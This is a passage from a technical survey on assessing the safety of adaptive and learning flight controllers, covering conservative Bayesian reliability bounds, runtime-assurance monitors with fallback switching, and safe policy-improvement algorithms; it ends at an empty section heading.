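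Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, give an example for a self-driving vehicle. The assessor is 90% sure that it causes at most one fatal event in 10 billion miles, and wants to claim at most one in 100 million, roughly the rate for American drivers. The least favourable prior puts 90% of the belief at exactly one in 10 billion and the other 10% just above one in 100 million. After n miles without a fatality, confidence in the claim is at least

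0.9(1 − 10⁻¹⁰)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − 10⁻¹⁰)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − 10⁻⁸)ⁿ]

which reaches 95% after 75.5 million miles. The 3/n rule would require 300 million.

The reduction in required miles comes almost entirely from the prior belief. An assessor who started only 50% sure would need about 297 million miles by the same calculation. The evidence for the 90% prior therefore needs as much scrutiny as the road tests.

### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

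*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses this method to compare a new system with the older one it replaces. Regulators already accept informal versions of the argument, including the French principle of being globally at least equivalent and the American rule that a new medical device can be "substantially equivalent" to one on the market. Littlewood and colleagues found that nobody appeared to have defined such claims mathematically.

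In their model, an old system A and a new system B do the same job in the same environment, and each has a fixed but unknown probability of failing on a demand, p_A and p_B. The assessor's belief that B is no worse is

P(p_B ≤ p_A) = c

Researchers later called this kind of belief "confidence in improvement". It is a belief that B is at least as good as A, and it doesn't specify how much better B might be. The assessor also believes, with probability 1 − α, that p_A is no greater than some value a. For example, c might be 0.9, and the assessor might be 99% sure that the old system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, so a = 0.001 and α = 0.01.

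If both beliefs are true, p_B is also at most a. The probability that both are true is at least M = c − α, or 0.89 in the example. In the worst case, p_B equals a with probability M, and otherwise equals some higher value z. The main theorem is that, after B passes n tests without failure, its expected failure probability is at most

S = [M a(1 − a)ⁿ + (1 − M) z(1 − z)ⁿ] / [M(1 − a)ⁿ + (1 − M)(1 − z)ⁿ]

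where z = (1 + nS)/(n + 1), as long as c is greater than α. This z is the value that makes S as large as possible. A lower z would do less harm, while a higher one would make it hard to explain how B had passed all its tests.

With no tests, the bound in the example is 0.111, because there is an 11% chance that the assessor's beliefs do not hold, in which case B might fail every time. Even a few tests reduce the bound sharply.

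| Tests passed by the new system | Bound on its expected failure probability | Bound if the old system also has a 50% chance of being fault-free |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0047 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00036 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.000037 |

In the middle column, the bound never falls below 0.001, however many tests B passes. The assessor has said only that A is no worse than 0.001 and that B is no worse than A, so under the least favourable prior B is never better than 0.001. Littlewood and colleagues admit that this can be too cautious to be useful. They propose that the assessor also state, if there is evidence for it, how likely A is to be much better than 0.001, or even free of faults.

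That remedy is harder to apply to a learning controller. In the last column, a 50% chance that A is fault-free and 90% confidence that B is no worse together imply at least a 40% chance that B is fault-free. B is fault-free only if it works correctly in every state it might reach by learning. A chance that high may be reasonable if engineers have proved the controller safe for all permitted settings, but probably not if they have only tested it.

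Littlewood and colleagues also warn that using A's distribution as the prior for B is too optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A. In one of their examples, the expected value of p_A is about 0.001. After B passes 100,000 tests, this prior gives an expected failure probability of about 0.000009, whereas the conservative bound is about 0.000026. The difference arises because, if A is poor, B may be only somewhat better, and the tests are less likely to expose a somewhat better system than a poor one.

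For an adaptive controller, c depends heavily on RC1A1. If adaptation never causes a failure that the conventional controller would have avoided, the adaptive controller cannot be worse. The doubt 1 − c must therefore account for false alarms about damage, bad learning and anything else that might cause such a failure. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had assigned c a numerical value, and the figures in their examples are only illustrative.

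### Using the old system's record

Salako, Strigini and Zhao extended the approach in 2021. They included A's failure-free record in the calculation, and they bounded the assessor's confidence that p_B meets a target instead of the expected value of p_B. A and B can also be the same system in two environments.

Confidence in improvement can take several forms. The assessor might be confident only that A is better than some value and that B is no worse than A. Or the assessor might be equally confident that B is no worse whether A is excellent, average or poor. These beliefs can lead to quite different testing requirements, even though they sound alike.

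In the vehicle example, the company has driven in one city without a fatality and wants to move to another that it believes is no more dangerous. If it has driven very little in the first city, it needs more miles in the second under the two-city argument than the 75.5 million it would need with no comparison. As the record in the first city grows, the requirement falls, in some cases to zero. Once that record passes several hundred million miles, the requirement starts to rise again, without limit.

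The rise occurs because the stated beliefs allow for a second city that is only just too dangerous when the first is extremely safe. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that experience would not normally support such a belief. The belief is partly reasonable, though, because a safer baseline is harder to match. A developer whose conventional controller has a spotless record should not assume that the record also counts in favour of the adaptive controller.

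They also describe several kinds of evidence for improvement, two of which show what is special about adaptive systems. One is adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system. The new system then fails only on demands that the old one would have failed on, so it cannot be worse unless the monitor causes problems. Adding adaptation gives no such guarantee, because it changes what the controller does as well as checking it.

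The other is stress testing, in which testers make difficult types of demand, such as flights in storms, more common than they are in service. If they change nothing else, the system should do at least as well in service as in the test.

This works only if the probability of failure on each type of demand stays the same. A drone that spends half its test flights in storms may learn to handle them well. In service, where one flight in a hundred meets a storm, it might forget how or never learn, and so fail in storms more often. A test that is harder for a conventional controller can train an adaptive one better. Engineers could avoid this problem by training each copy on a realistic mix of weather, then turning off its learning before the stress test.

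Littlewood and colleagues give a real example of misplaced confidence about a new environment. Engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's inertial platform, which tracks its motion, on Ariane 5, in the mistaken belief that the new rocket would be no more demanding for it.

### Many possible priors at once

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general solution to a common form of the problem. The assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into intervals and assigns a probability to each, but doesn't specify how that probability is distributed within the interval. The paper's theorem gives the lowest probability that the software will handle its next m demands correctly, after k successes and r failures. Earlier work mostly solved particular cases by separate methods.

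They compare their method with a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Under that prior, the probability of m more successes after k successes and no failures is

(k + 1)/(k + m + 1)

so software that passes 4,602 tests has a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands. Salako and Muhammad then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three intervals, with boundaries at one in a million and one in 10,000. The same claim now requires 46,861 tests, about ten times as many. Most of the apparent strength of the original result came from the exact shape of the prior, which an assessor might have chosen merely for convenience.

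One failure among the tests raises the total to 9,229 under the uniform prior and 52,320 under the conservative method. With only two intervals, a single failure reduces the conservative result to zero, however many tests succeed, because the assessor has not ruled out a system that almost always fails. A developer who expects an adaptive controller to fail occasionally during testing should therefore gather more detailed prior evidence first.

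### When the failure probability changes during the test

All these results assume a fixed failure probability, and most assume independent tests. An adaptive controller can break both assumptions.

Dependence between tests is the easier problem. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) note that one failure can make another more likely, as when a failure corrupts the software's internal state or an aircraft flies into worsening weather. Their method lets the assessor doubt that tests are independent and still reach a conservative result. Surprisingly, it sometimes justifies less confidence in a system that never fails in testing than in one that fails a few times. This is probably because an unbroken run of successes could mean that the results are closely linked rather than that failures are rare, whereas isolated failures suggest that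 the results are not linked.

However, the overall failure probability in their model stays the same throughout. Suppose instead that it changes as the controller learns, so that pᵢ is the probability of failing on demand i, given everything that has happened so far. If learning followed a fixed course, the probability of surviving all n demands would be

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) ≤ e^−(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

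If the sum of the failure probabilities pᵢ were more than 3, the probability of a test with no failures would be below 5%. The 95% bound of 3/n therefore still holds, but it applies to the average failure probability during the test. A slightly longer argument gives the same bound when learning depends on chance events. Neither argument limits the probability of failure on the next demand.

For example, a controller could fly without failure for 299,000 hours and then learn something that makes it fail once every 1,000 hours. It would have a 37% chance of completing a 300,000-hour test without a failure. Its average failure rate over the test would be a third of the baseline's one in 100,000 hours, but it would enter service with a failure rate 100 times the baseline's.

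Reliability growth models allow the failure rate to change, but they were built for testers who fix a fault after each failure. In data from a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, the estimated mean time to failure after 40 failures was 1/22 of the test time so far. After 130 failures it was 1/70, because the remaining faults caused failures less often, so repairing each one brought less improvement. These models mostly assume that repairs work. A learning controller changes even when nothing has failed, and the change may make it worse.

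Engineers can also apply the methods for replacing an old system to each update, treating the controller before the update as A and the controller after it as B. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) takes this approach to vehicles that change too often for their makers to repeat all the road tests. But each update needs its own evidence that it did no harm, which is hard to provide for a controller that updates many times a minute, and small doubts can accumulate over many updates.

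A developer could also count the first 100 hours of a drone's life as a single test, instead of one flight, starting from factory settings and including everything the drone learns. The controller's failure probability may vary within those 100 hours, but the probability that a new drone fails during them is fixed, provided that the drones meet the same mix of conditions and do not share what they learn. The baseline fails in about one in 1,000 such lives, so engineers would need about 3,000 simulated lives without a failure. This is 300,000 hours again, but the result now applies to a controller that learns.

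It applies only to the first 100 hours. An operator could stay within the tested period by resetting each drone to its factory settings after 100 hours, but the drone would lose what it had learned.

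## Limits, monitors and switches between baseline and adaptive control

Even thorough testing covers only what a controller has learned by the end of the tests. A developer can use the system's design to argue that later learning will also be safe. Alexander and colleagues describe two suitable designs. In B1, the adaptive controller has built-in limits that keep the aircraft within safe bounds. In B2, a separate monitor watches the aircraft and changes or overrides the controller's commands if necessary. A developer can also let a conventional controller fly the aircraft and start adaptation only in an emergency.

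### Limits inside the controller

Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, noted that neural networks in safety-critical systems usually had only advisory roles, because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for a greater role. They proposed four safety criteria. The network must compute the intended function, or a safe part of it. Its behaviour must be predictable and repeatable, so that further learning does not spoil what it already does correctly. It must tolerate faulty inputs, and it must never produce a hazardous output.

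These criteria are hard to check in an ordinary neural network, whose behaviour depends on many weights that mean little individually. *Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (Kurd and Kelly, 2007) therefore defines a constrained network built from fuzzy rules, the safety critical artificial neural network (SCANN). One rule for an engine might be that if the compressor is turning fast and the air is cold, fuel flow should be moderate. Engineers can read such a rule and attach limits to it from a hazard analysis, and the network can learn only within those limits.

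*Using Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks in Gas Turbine Aero-Engine Control* (Kurd and Kelly, 2005) had already applied the idea to a jet engine. One danger in such an engine is surge, a disturbance of the airflow that can cause a loss of thrust or destroy the engine. Engineers keep the engine some distance, called the surge margin, from the conditions in which surge begins. In an example from *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in ‘Intelligent’ Aero-Engine Control*, by Kurd, Kelly and colleagues, the margin is 6.6% in ordinary operation but only 1% when the aircraft needs maximum thrust to avoid a collision. A network with a fixed limit of 6.6% would withhold thrust that could save the aircraft.

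Kurd and colleagues propose a system that changes the limits during flight, using the engine's condition and predictions of future risk. But changing the limits can make the controller's output jump. If the engine is burning 1.2 kilograms of fuel per second and the new limit is 1.0, the controller must either cut the flow at once or exceed the limit for a while. The engine's condition may also change before the new limits are ready. The safety argument then depends on the program that sets the limits, which must work in conditions that engineers did not expect.

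Fixed limits are useful evidence for RC1A1, the assumption that emergency features do no harm where the baseline is already safe, because the limits apply whatever the network learns. They support the first two subgoals of RC1 only if they keep the network close to the baseline's behaviour. A range of fuel flows wide enough for every safe flight also includes many flows that the conventional controller would not choose at a given moment.

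### A proof for every learned value

Tiwari, in *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, tried to prove that an adaptive flight controller works whatever its neural network has learned. In this controller, a conventional part calculates how to turn the aircraft at the desired rates, using a model of the undamaged aircraft. The network adds a correction n, which should cancel the effect f of any damage. If e is the error in one rate, such as roll, then

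de/dt = −Kₚe − Kᵢ∫e dt + (n − f)

where Kₚ and Kᵢ are fixed positive gains. The proof needs a quantity V that cannot be negative and that falls whenever the error is too large. Tiwari used an algebra program to search for one, but the reasoning is easiest to follow with V = e² + Kᵢ(∫e dt)². Its rate of change is

dV/dt = −2Kₚe² + 2e(n − f)

Tiwari assumed that n − f stays between −1 and 1. Since Kₚ is at least 2.8 in the model, V falls at a rate of more than 3 whenever the size of the error exceeds 1. V cannot fall forever, so the size of the error must eventually return to 1 or less.

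This result holds for any initial weights and any type of damage, as long as the network's correction is accurate enough. That condition assumes much of what learning is supposed to achieve. The theorem also guarantees the outcome only eventually, which may be too late for an aircraft near the ground. The model puts no limit on how far the control surfaces can move, whereas a real rudder has a stop. Tiwari also showed that the weights remain bounded, but only for damage that does not change and under a further assumption about the network that Tiwari calls strong.

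In the same equation, a conventional controller makes no correction, so n is zero and its error depends on the whole of f. The adaptive controller does better if n − f is smaller in magnitude than f. But on a healthy aircraft f is close to zero, so any sizeable correction makes the error worse. If engineers limited n to 0.1, the error on a healthy aircraft would eventually return to about 0.04 or less, but the network could then correct only for slight damage.

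Some adaptive controllers estimate a new model of the damaged aircraft from its recent motion. Tiwari found that recursive least squares, a common method for this, may not improve the estimate if the data vary too little. In the worst case, the estimate stayed 100% wrong however many updates were made. With random variations of 0.1% in the data, it was still about 10% wrong after 10,000 updates. The aircraft model in the study came close to this worst case. Multiplying the data by a large factor made the estimate improve faster, so the analysis helped improve the design as well as check it.

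More recent methods train a neural-network controller together with a certificate, such as a function like V, that a verification program can check. The certificate applies to the network as trained, so if the network keeps learning, engineers need either a new check after each change or a proof that covers the changes in advance.

### Limits that leave room to adapt

Some airliners limit how fast an actuator can move, or how long it can move at full speed, and engineers have put limiters on the experimental controllers of research aircraft. A limit meant to contain an adaptive controller can also remove the benefit of adapting. Suppose a drone normally needs up to 5 degrees of aileron, so its designers limit the adaptive controller to 8. If the drone loses part of a wing and needs 12 degrees to stay level, it will roll over even if the controller has learned the right correction.

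Alexander and colleagues therefore assume that engineers must set the limits in terms of how the aircraft moves, such as its bank angle or airspeed. Alternatively, limits could form a hierarchy, in which a limiter for the whole aircraft can override the limiter on an actuator. The whole-aircraft limiter could allow 12 degrees of aileron as long as the drone stayed within its permitted bank angle. The researchers based their argument on the simpler approach because a hierarchy may be difficult to design.

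A limit on the aircraft's motion is harder to enforce than a limit on an actuator. A limiter can cap the aileron at 8 degrees just by measuring the aileron's position, but to keep the bank angle below 45 degrees it must predict how the aircraft will respond, and damage makes that response uncertain. Alexander and colleagues said they lacked the expertise to judge how far this was possible, and asked NASA for guidance.

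### A monitor with a trusted fallback

In B2, the monitor must detect when the aircraft's motion departs from the motion the controller's commands were meant to produce, and be able to correct it by changing the actuator commands. Alexander and colleagues suggest that the main controller could be conventional and the monitor adaptive. But the monitor would need a lot of authority over the aircraft, which might make it harder to certify.

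The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, combines a complex main controller that engineers do not fully trust, a simple controller that they have verified, and a decision module that chooses between them. The decision module keeps the complex controller active only while the simple one could still recover the system.

In 2017, the standards organisation ASTM International published a similar design for unmanned aircraft in its standard F3269, which it extended to other aircraft in 2021. This approach is generally called runtime assurance. The design has an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. Developers must build these parts with enough rigour for the hazards involved, but they can build the complex function being monitored with less rigour. For a comparative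 claim, the adaptive controller would be the complex function and the baseline would be the recovery function.

### The last safe moment to switch

A monitor must switch to the fallback controller before the aircraft is in danger, because the fallback needs time and space to recover it. The recoverable region is the set of states from which the fallback can keep the aircraft safe. The monitor must switch early enough that the aircraft is still in this region when the fallback takes effect, whatever the adaptive controller does before then.

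For example, a drone may be flying at speed v towards the edge of its permitted area. The switch takes τ seconds, during which the adaptive controller could accelerate the drone at a₁. The fallback then brakes at a₂. The drone therefore needs a distance of

D = vτ + ½a₁τ² + (v + a₁τ)²/(2a₂)

The first two terms of D are the distance the drone covers during the delay, and the last is its braking distance. At 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and both accelerations at 4 metres per second squared, D is 10 + 0.5 + 60.5 = 71 metres. The delay must include the time between the monitor's checks. If the drone's position could be wrong by 3 metres, the monitor should switch at 74 metres.

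Most aircraft have too many variables for such a simple formula. If the aircraft behaves roughly linearly under the fallback, engineers can calculate a safe region in advance. They describe the aircraft's departure from steady flight by a list of numbers x, and look for a matrix P such that xᵀPx never increases under the fallback. They scale P so that every state with xᵀPx of 1 or less is within the aircraft's safety limits. In flight, the monitor calculates xᵀPx and switches to the fallback before it can exceed 1.

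A monitor can also simulate the fallback during flight. At each check, it works out where the adaptive controller could take the aircraft before the next check, and whether the fallback could recover it from there. This takes more computing power but may avoid unnecessary switches, because a region calculated in advance often leaves out many states the fallback could handle.

Another option is a filter that changes commands only as much as necessary. It might limit the drone's speed towards the edge to 0.2 metres per second for each metre of distance left, which is 20 metres per second at 100 metres and 10 at 50 metres. The drone would slow smoothly and, ignoring delays, would never have to brake harder than 4 metres per second squared. The adaptive controller would keep control of everything else. However, the filter would start to slow the drone at 100 metres, whereas a switch could wait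 until 71.

Damage can make all these calculations wrong. If the damaged drone can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it needs 131.5 metres, and a monitor that still switches at 71 metres will be 60.5 metres too late. After severe wing damage, the baseline may be unable to fly the aircraft from any state, in which case the recoverable region is empty and there is no safe moment to switch.

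### How much a monitor helps

Like Hauge and Stølen's Trusted Backup pattern, this design suits the first two subgoals of RC1 better than the third. A false alarm puts the baseline in charge, which does little harm when the baseline can fly the aircraft safely. The developer could disable the switch after damage that only the adaptive controller can handle, but the aircraft would then have no protection from that controller's mistakes.

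*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives a way to estimate the benefit of a monitor. The paper considers a monitor so simple that it is "possibly perfect", meaning that it might never fail however long it operates. Evidence of perfection could include a mathematical proof that the monitor meets its specification. Nobody can be certain that a monitor is perfect, so the paper uses the probability that it is imperfect. If this probability is 0.001, about one in 1,000 monitors developed in a similar way would ever fail.

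The rate of dangerous failures that the monitor misses is then at most

M₁ + F_A × P_B1

where F_A is the main controller's failure rate and P_B1 is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could make it miss a failure. M₁ is the rate of missed failures due to anything the two share, such as sensors. Multiplying F_A by P_B1 is valid because the existence of a flaw in the monitor gives no information about when the controller will fail. Engineers cannot simply multiply the failure rates of two ordinary controllers, because a situation that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other. Littlewood and Rushby also assume, cautiously, that an imperfect monitor misses every failure.

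Suppose an adaptive controller fails once in 10,000 hours, the baseline fails once in 100,000, and P_B1 is 0.001. Without shared faults, the monitor would miss at most one failure in 10 million hours. Learning could make the controller 100 times less reliable before missed failures became as frequent as baseline failures. A monitor can therefore protect against a failure rate that rises after testing, if the fallback can recover the aircraft each time.

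Shared sensors can remove much of this benefit. If they mislead both the controller and the monitor once in a million hours, missed failures become about 11 times as frequent. Giving the monitor an independent sensor would help, but further verification of its software would not.

The monitor and the main system can also share a design mistake. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps that moved fuel between tanks, and the one that appeared healthier was in charge. It calculated the right commands but could not send them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer discarded its alarms unless both pump computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers may have wanted to avoid false alarms. They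 suggest monitoring how fuel is distributed among the tanks, which could have revealed the problem much earlier.

Handing over from the adaptive controller to the baseline can be dangerous. If the adaptive controller is holding the rudder at 6 degrees against a crosswind and the baseline starts from zero, the rudder will jump when the aircraft is already close to its limits. The baseline can avoid this by tracking the rudder's position while on standby. Engineers should test handovers from the edge of the recoverable region, because a smooth handover in steady flight is weak evidence that one will be smooth in an emergency.

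### Adaptation held in reserve

Rushby expects passenger aircraft to use adaptive control only when conventional control cannot cope, because safety-critical functions that adapt all the time seem especially hard to certify. With part-time adaptation, the baseline flies the aircraft in the conditions it handles safely. The system therefore meets the first two subgoals of RC1 almost automatically, as long as adaptation never starts by mistake. As with Type 0 adaptation, the developer must also stop the adaptive software from interfering with the conventional software.

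The third subgoal is harder. A controller that adapts all the time may already have learned a lot about the aircraft when damage occurs, but one that starts in an emergency may have only seconds to learn. A false alarm is also more serious than in the Simplex architecture, because it switches a healthy aircraft away from the trusted controller.

Alexander and colleagues require the flight-control sensors to show when the aircraft reaches the edge of the safe region, for instance because it is stalling or yawing too much. The system must then change mode quickly enough to act before the aircraft becomes unsafe. They expect this to be especially hard if the controller learns during flight. Sensors generally cannot detect damage directly, so the system must infer it from the aircraft's motion.

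Quick detection conflicts with the York goal of avoiding false alarms. For example, wing damage might make a drone roll at 60 degrees per second, and recovery might be impossible once it has rolled 60 degrees. The system then has one second to detect the damage and adapt. A strong gust could produce the same roll rate for half a second. Waiting to rule out a gust would leave the system only half a second to adapt, but without that wait it would start the emergency mode in every strong gust.

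The York report also describes a controller that does not need to detect boundaries, because it continuously responds to how well the aircraft is flying. It cannot switch modes at the wrong time, and it might tolerate the loss of some sensors. However, its adaptive rules would have authority throughout the flight, so the developer would again have to show that they do not harm a healthy aircraft.

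### Monitoring the safety case's assumptions

Rushby suggests using the conventional system's safety case to decide when to switch. A sound case lists every assumption on which the system's safety depends. If a monitor detects in flight that one of these assumptions has been violated, the case no longer applies, and the aircraft may need adaptive control.

To show how engineers can find such assumptions, Rushby analysed two computers that calculate the same command while a checker compares their outputs. He used a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible behaviour for violations of a claim, to look for undetected errors. It found one case in which both computers failed and gave the same wrong answer, and others in which the device that distributed sensor data gave them different or wrong inputs. Rushby added assumptions to exclude these cases until the model checker could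 prove that the pair would either report a fault or send the correct command.

The final proof assumes that two faulty computers give different outputs, that different inputs lead to different outputs, and that identical inputs are correct. The checker can detect different inputs by comparing them, but this comparison doesn't show whether identical inputs are correct, so engineers must study how the device that distributes the inputs could fail.

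Some assumptions are impossible to check in flight. Rushby's *Runtime Certification* (2008) gives the example of a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, on 1 August 2005. The unit that measured its motion restarted with two faulty accelerometers, although its software assumed that at most one would be faulty. The autopilot responded to essentially random data, and the aircraft made repeated wild movements. A monitor could not have checked the assumption directly, because doing so would have required a reliable way to identify faulty accelerometers.

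A monitor can also compare the software's behaviour with a record of how it behaved in testing, and raise an alarm if it does something different. This suits part-time adaptation, because the conventional controller should behave in service much as it did in tests, whereas a learning controller is supposed to change. But unusual behaviour may only mean that the aircraft is in a situation nobody tested. Rushby thinks it may then be better to record the anomaly than to start a recovery.

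Checking the software's detailed requirements is less useful, because every component may meet its own requirements while the aircraft as a whole is unsafe. Rushby recommends monitoring properties that relate more directly to safety. A monitor can check whether the fuel pumps have run in the past hour, for example, but not whether they will eventually run.

A violated assumption is not always dangerous. An aircraft with two faulty accelerometers might still fly safely using other data. For RC1, the trigger should therefore indicate both that the baseline's safety case no longer applies and that the baseline is likely to lose the aircraft. Otherwise, the system may start adapting in conditions that the baseline could have handled.

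A monitor can cause a failure if it checks the wrong signal. On American Airlines Flight 903, the pilots lost their displays because a monitor treated a genuine roll rate as an error. The monitor was meant to detect a failed data bus, which carries data between the aircraft's systems. Littlewood and Rushby point out that it worked as specified, but its designers had chosen a poor indicator of a failed bus. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably unsuitable there, and suggest alternatives such as a fault-tolerant bus or checksums to detect corrupted data.

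A switch to adaptive control could go wrong in the same way. A high roll-rate reading might result from wing damage, but it could also result from a faulty sensor or from pilots recovering a healthy aircraft from a stall.

### The cost of switching by mistake

In full, the bound on risk from the 2009 slides by Rushby is

risk ≤ f·c₁·(C + P_A1·P_B1) + (1 − f)·c₂·P_B2

The published paper by Littlewood and Rushby explains the terms for two channels, A and B, either of which can trigger a safety response. Channel A is complex and probably contains faults, while channel B is possibly perfect. As before, f is the proportion of flights that need adaptive control, c₁ is the cost of failing to adapt on one of them, and c₂ is the cost of adapting on any other flight. If the response is a switch to adaptive control, the other symbols mean:

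- C: the probability of a fault that affects both channels, such as a mistake in the safety requirements;
- P_A1: the probability that channel A fails to trigger the switch when it should;
- P_B1: the probability that channel B has a flaw that could make it miss a needed switch;
- P_B2: the probability that channel B has a flaw that could make it switch unnecessarily.

Suppose that one flight in a million needs adaptation (f = 10⁻⁶), failing to adapt on such a flight always loses the aircraft (c₁ = 1), and adapting unnecessarily loses it one time in ten (c₂ = 0.1). An aircraft that never adapts then has a risk of 10⁻⁶ per flight.

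Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for P_A1 and 10⁻² for P_B1 as plausible values. With these values, missed switches add only 10⁻⁶ × (10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁵) = 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to the risk. Unnecessary switches add about 0.1 × P_B2, so P_B2 must stay below about 10⁻⁵ for them to add less risk than never adapting.

This requirement is hard to meet. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a well-verified channel. Even at 10⁻⁴, the loss from unnecessary switches in the example would be ten times the loss from never adapting.

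However, the bound in the slides assumes that a flawed monitor switches unnecessarily on every flight. The published version multiplies P_B2 by the flawed monitor's false-alarm rate. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that testing could support a rate of around 10⁻³, which would make this term about a thousand times smaller if the rate applies per flight.

| P_B2 | Risk per flight if a flawed monitor switches wrongly on every flight | Risk per flight if it does so on one flight in 1,000 |
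|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |

The published version also includes false alarms from channel A, which the slides leave out. If channel A can start adaptation by itself, it must do so unnecessarily on fewer than one flight in 100,000, or its false alarms alone will make the system less safe than never adapting. That rate may be hard to achieve because channel A is the complex one.

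The estimates for the two channels may also be linked. An assessor who sees channel A fail in testing might suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements for both. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, addresses this kind of dependence. It also replaces perfection with "quasi-perfection", which allows a channel a chance of failure too small to matter in practice.

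Reducing c₂ may be easier than building a nearly perfect monitor. If only one unnecessary switch in 1,000 caused a loss because the adaptive controller could fly a healthy aircraft well, P_B2 could be as high as 10⁻³ even under the more cautious bound. Limits on the network's correction and a safe way to return control to the baseline after a false alarm could help justify such a low c₂. But this would support only a claim of lower total risk, because RC1A1 allows no added risk in ordinary flight.

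The example also assumes that a timely switch always saves the aircraft. If adaptation saved only 40% of the aircraft that would otherwise be lost, the benefit would fall to 4 × 10⁻⁷ per flight, and P_B2 would have to stay below about 4 × 10⁻⁶.

Littlewood and Rushby's probability of imperfection does not cover the problem on Flight 903, where the monitor correctly checked an unsuitable property. In the slides, Rushby considers this the most likely kind of flaw. Let q be the probability that the monitored property triggers a switch on a flight that does not need one, even though the monitor works as specified. If c₂ is 0.1, q must also be below about 10⁻⁵.

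Engineers can estimate q safely by running the monitor on conventional aircraft with its switch disconnected. If it never triggers in 300,000 typical flights, they can be 95% confident that q is below 10⁻⁵. Few of those flights would include a stall or a violent recovery, so engineers should also run the monitor in simulated upsets, where a false alarm could do the most harm.

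## Learning algorithms that promise to do no worse than a baseline

A monitor can take control away from a learning system that has gone wrong. Machine-learning researchers have also designed algorithms that adopt new behaviour only if the data suggest it will do about as well as the baseline behaviour it replaces, or better. This resembles the comparative claim in a safety case, but most of these algorithms compare rewards rather than accidents.

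### Policy, reward and return

In reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, a program's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. For each state, such as a drone's position, speed and battery charge, the policy gives the probability of each action. After each action the program receives a reward, a number its designers chose to measure success. The return is the total reward over a flight, though designers usually discount later rewards, making them count for less. Chance events such as gusts affect every flight, so researchers compare policies by expected return, the average over many flights.

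The baseline policy is the one already in use, which for an adaptive drone could be the conventional controller. Safe policy improvement means finding a new policy π whose expected return ρ(π) is unlikely to be much lower than the baseline's, ρ(π_b):

P(ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ζ is the largest acceptable shortfall, much like the margin in a non-inferiority test, and δ is the largest acceptable probability that the shortfall exceeds ζ. If the baseline's expected return is 0.60, and ζ and δ are both 0.05, there must be at least a 95% chance that the new policy's expected return is 0.55 or more.

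### Testing a candidate on old records

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes an algorithm that tests a new policy without running it. The algorithm uses a fifth of the baseline's operating records to choose one candidate policy, then tests that candidate on the rest. It keeps the two sets apart because a search through many policies favours those that happen to look good on the records searched. Even with two policies, each with a 5% chance of wrongly passing, the chance that at least one wrongly passes could be as high as 10%.

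The records show what happened under the baseline, so the algorithm must reweight them to evaluate the candidate. If the baseline climbed over an obstacle 20% of the time and the candidate would do so 60% of the time, flights on which the drone climbed count three times as much. The algorithm multiplies these ratios over all the decisions in a flight. After ten such decisions, one flight could count 59,049 times as much, and a few flights could determine the whole estimate.

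The algorithm uses the reweighted returns to calculate a lower limit on the candidate's expected return, usually with 95% confidence. It releases the candidate only if this limit is at least as high as the baseline's return. Otherwise it reports "No Solution Found" and the baseline stays in use.

Thomas and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small grid, a simulated car climbing a hill, and web advertising with data from a large company. On the car task, the most cautious method of calculating the limit could improve the policy with 900 recorded runs, while a method that relied on approximations needed as few as 50. The algorithm wrongly released a policy in fewer than 0.6% of trials on the car task and in none on the other two, well below the 5% it allowed.

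The reference figure in these experiments was an estimate of the baseline's return. If the true return were 0.60 but the estimate were 0.55, a candidate with a return of 0.56 could pass. A safety case that uses this method therefore needs evidence that the developer did not underestimate the baseline.

Each repetition of the procedure adds another chance of error. The 2015 paper gave the probability of releasing at least one bad policy in k rounds as at most 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ. With δ at 0.05, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds. To guarantee an overall probability of at most 5% over 1,000 rounds, a developer would have to set δ to 0.00005 for each round.

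*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses a similar test for a driving policy, and each candidate that passes becomes the baseline for the next. If the test allowed a shortfall ζ of 0.01, ten updates could each pass and together leave the vehicle 0.1 below the original policy. Also comparing each candidate with the original baseline would prevent this.

### Copying the baseline where data are few

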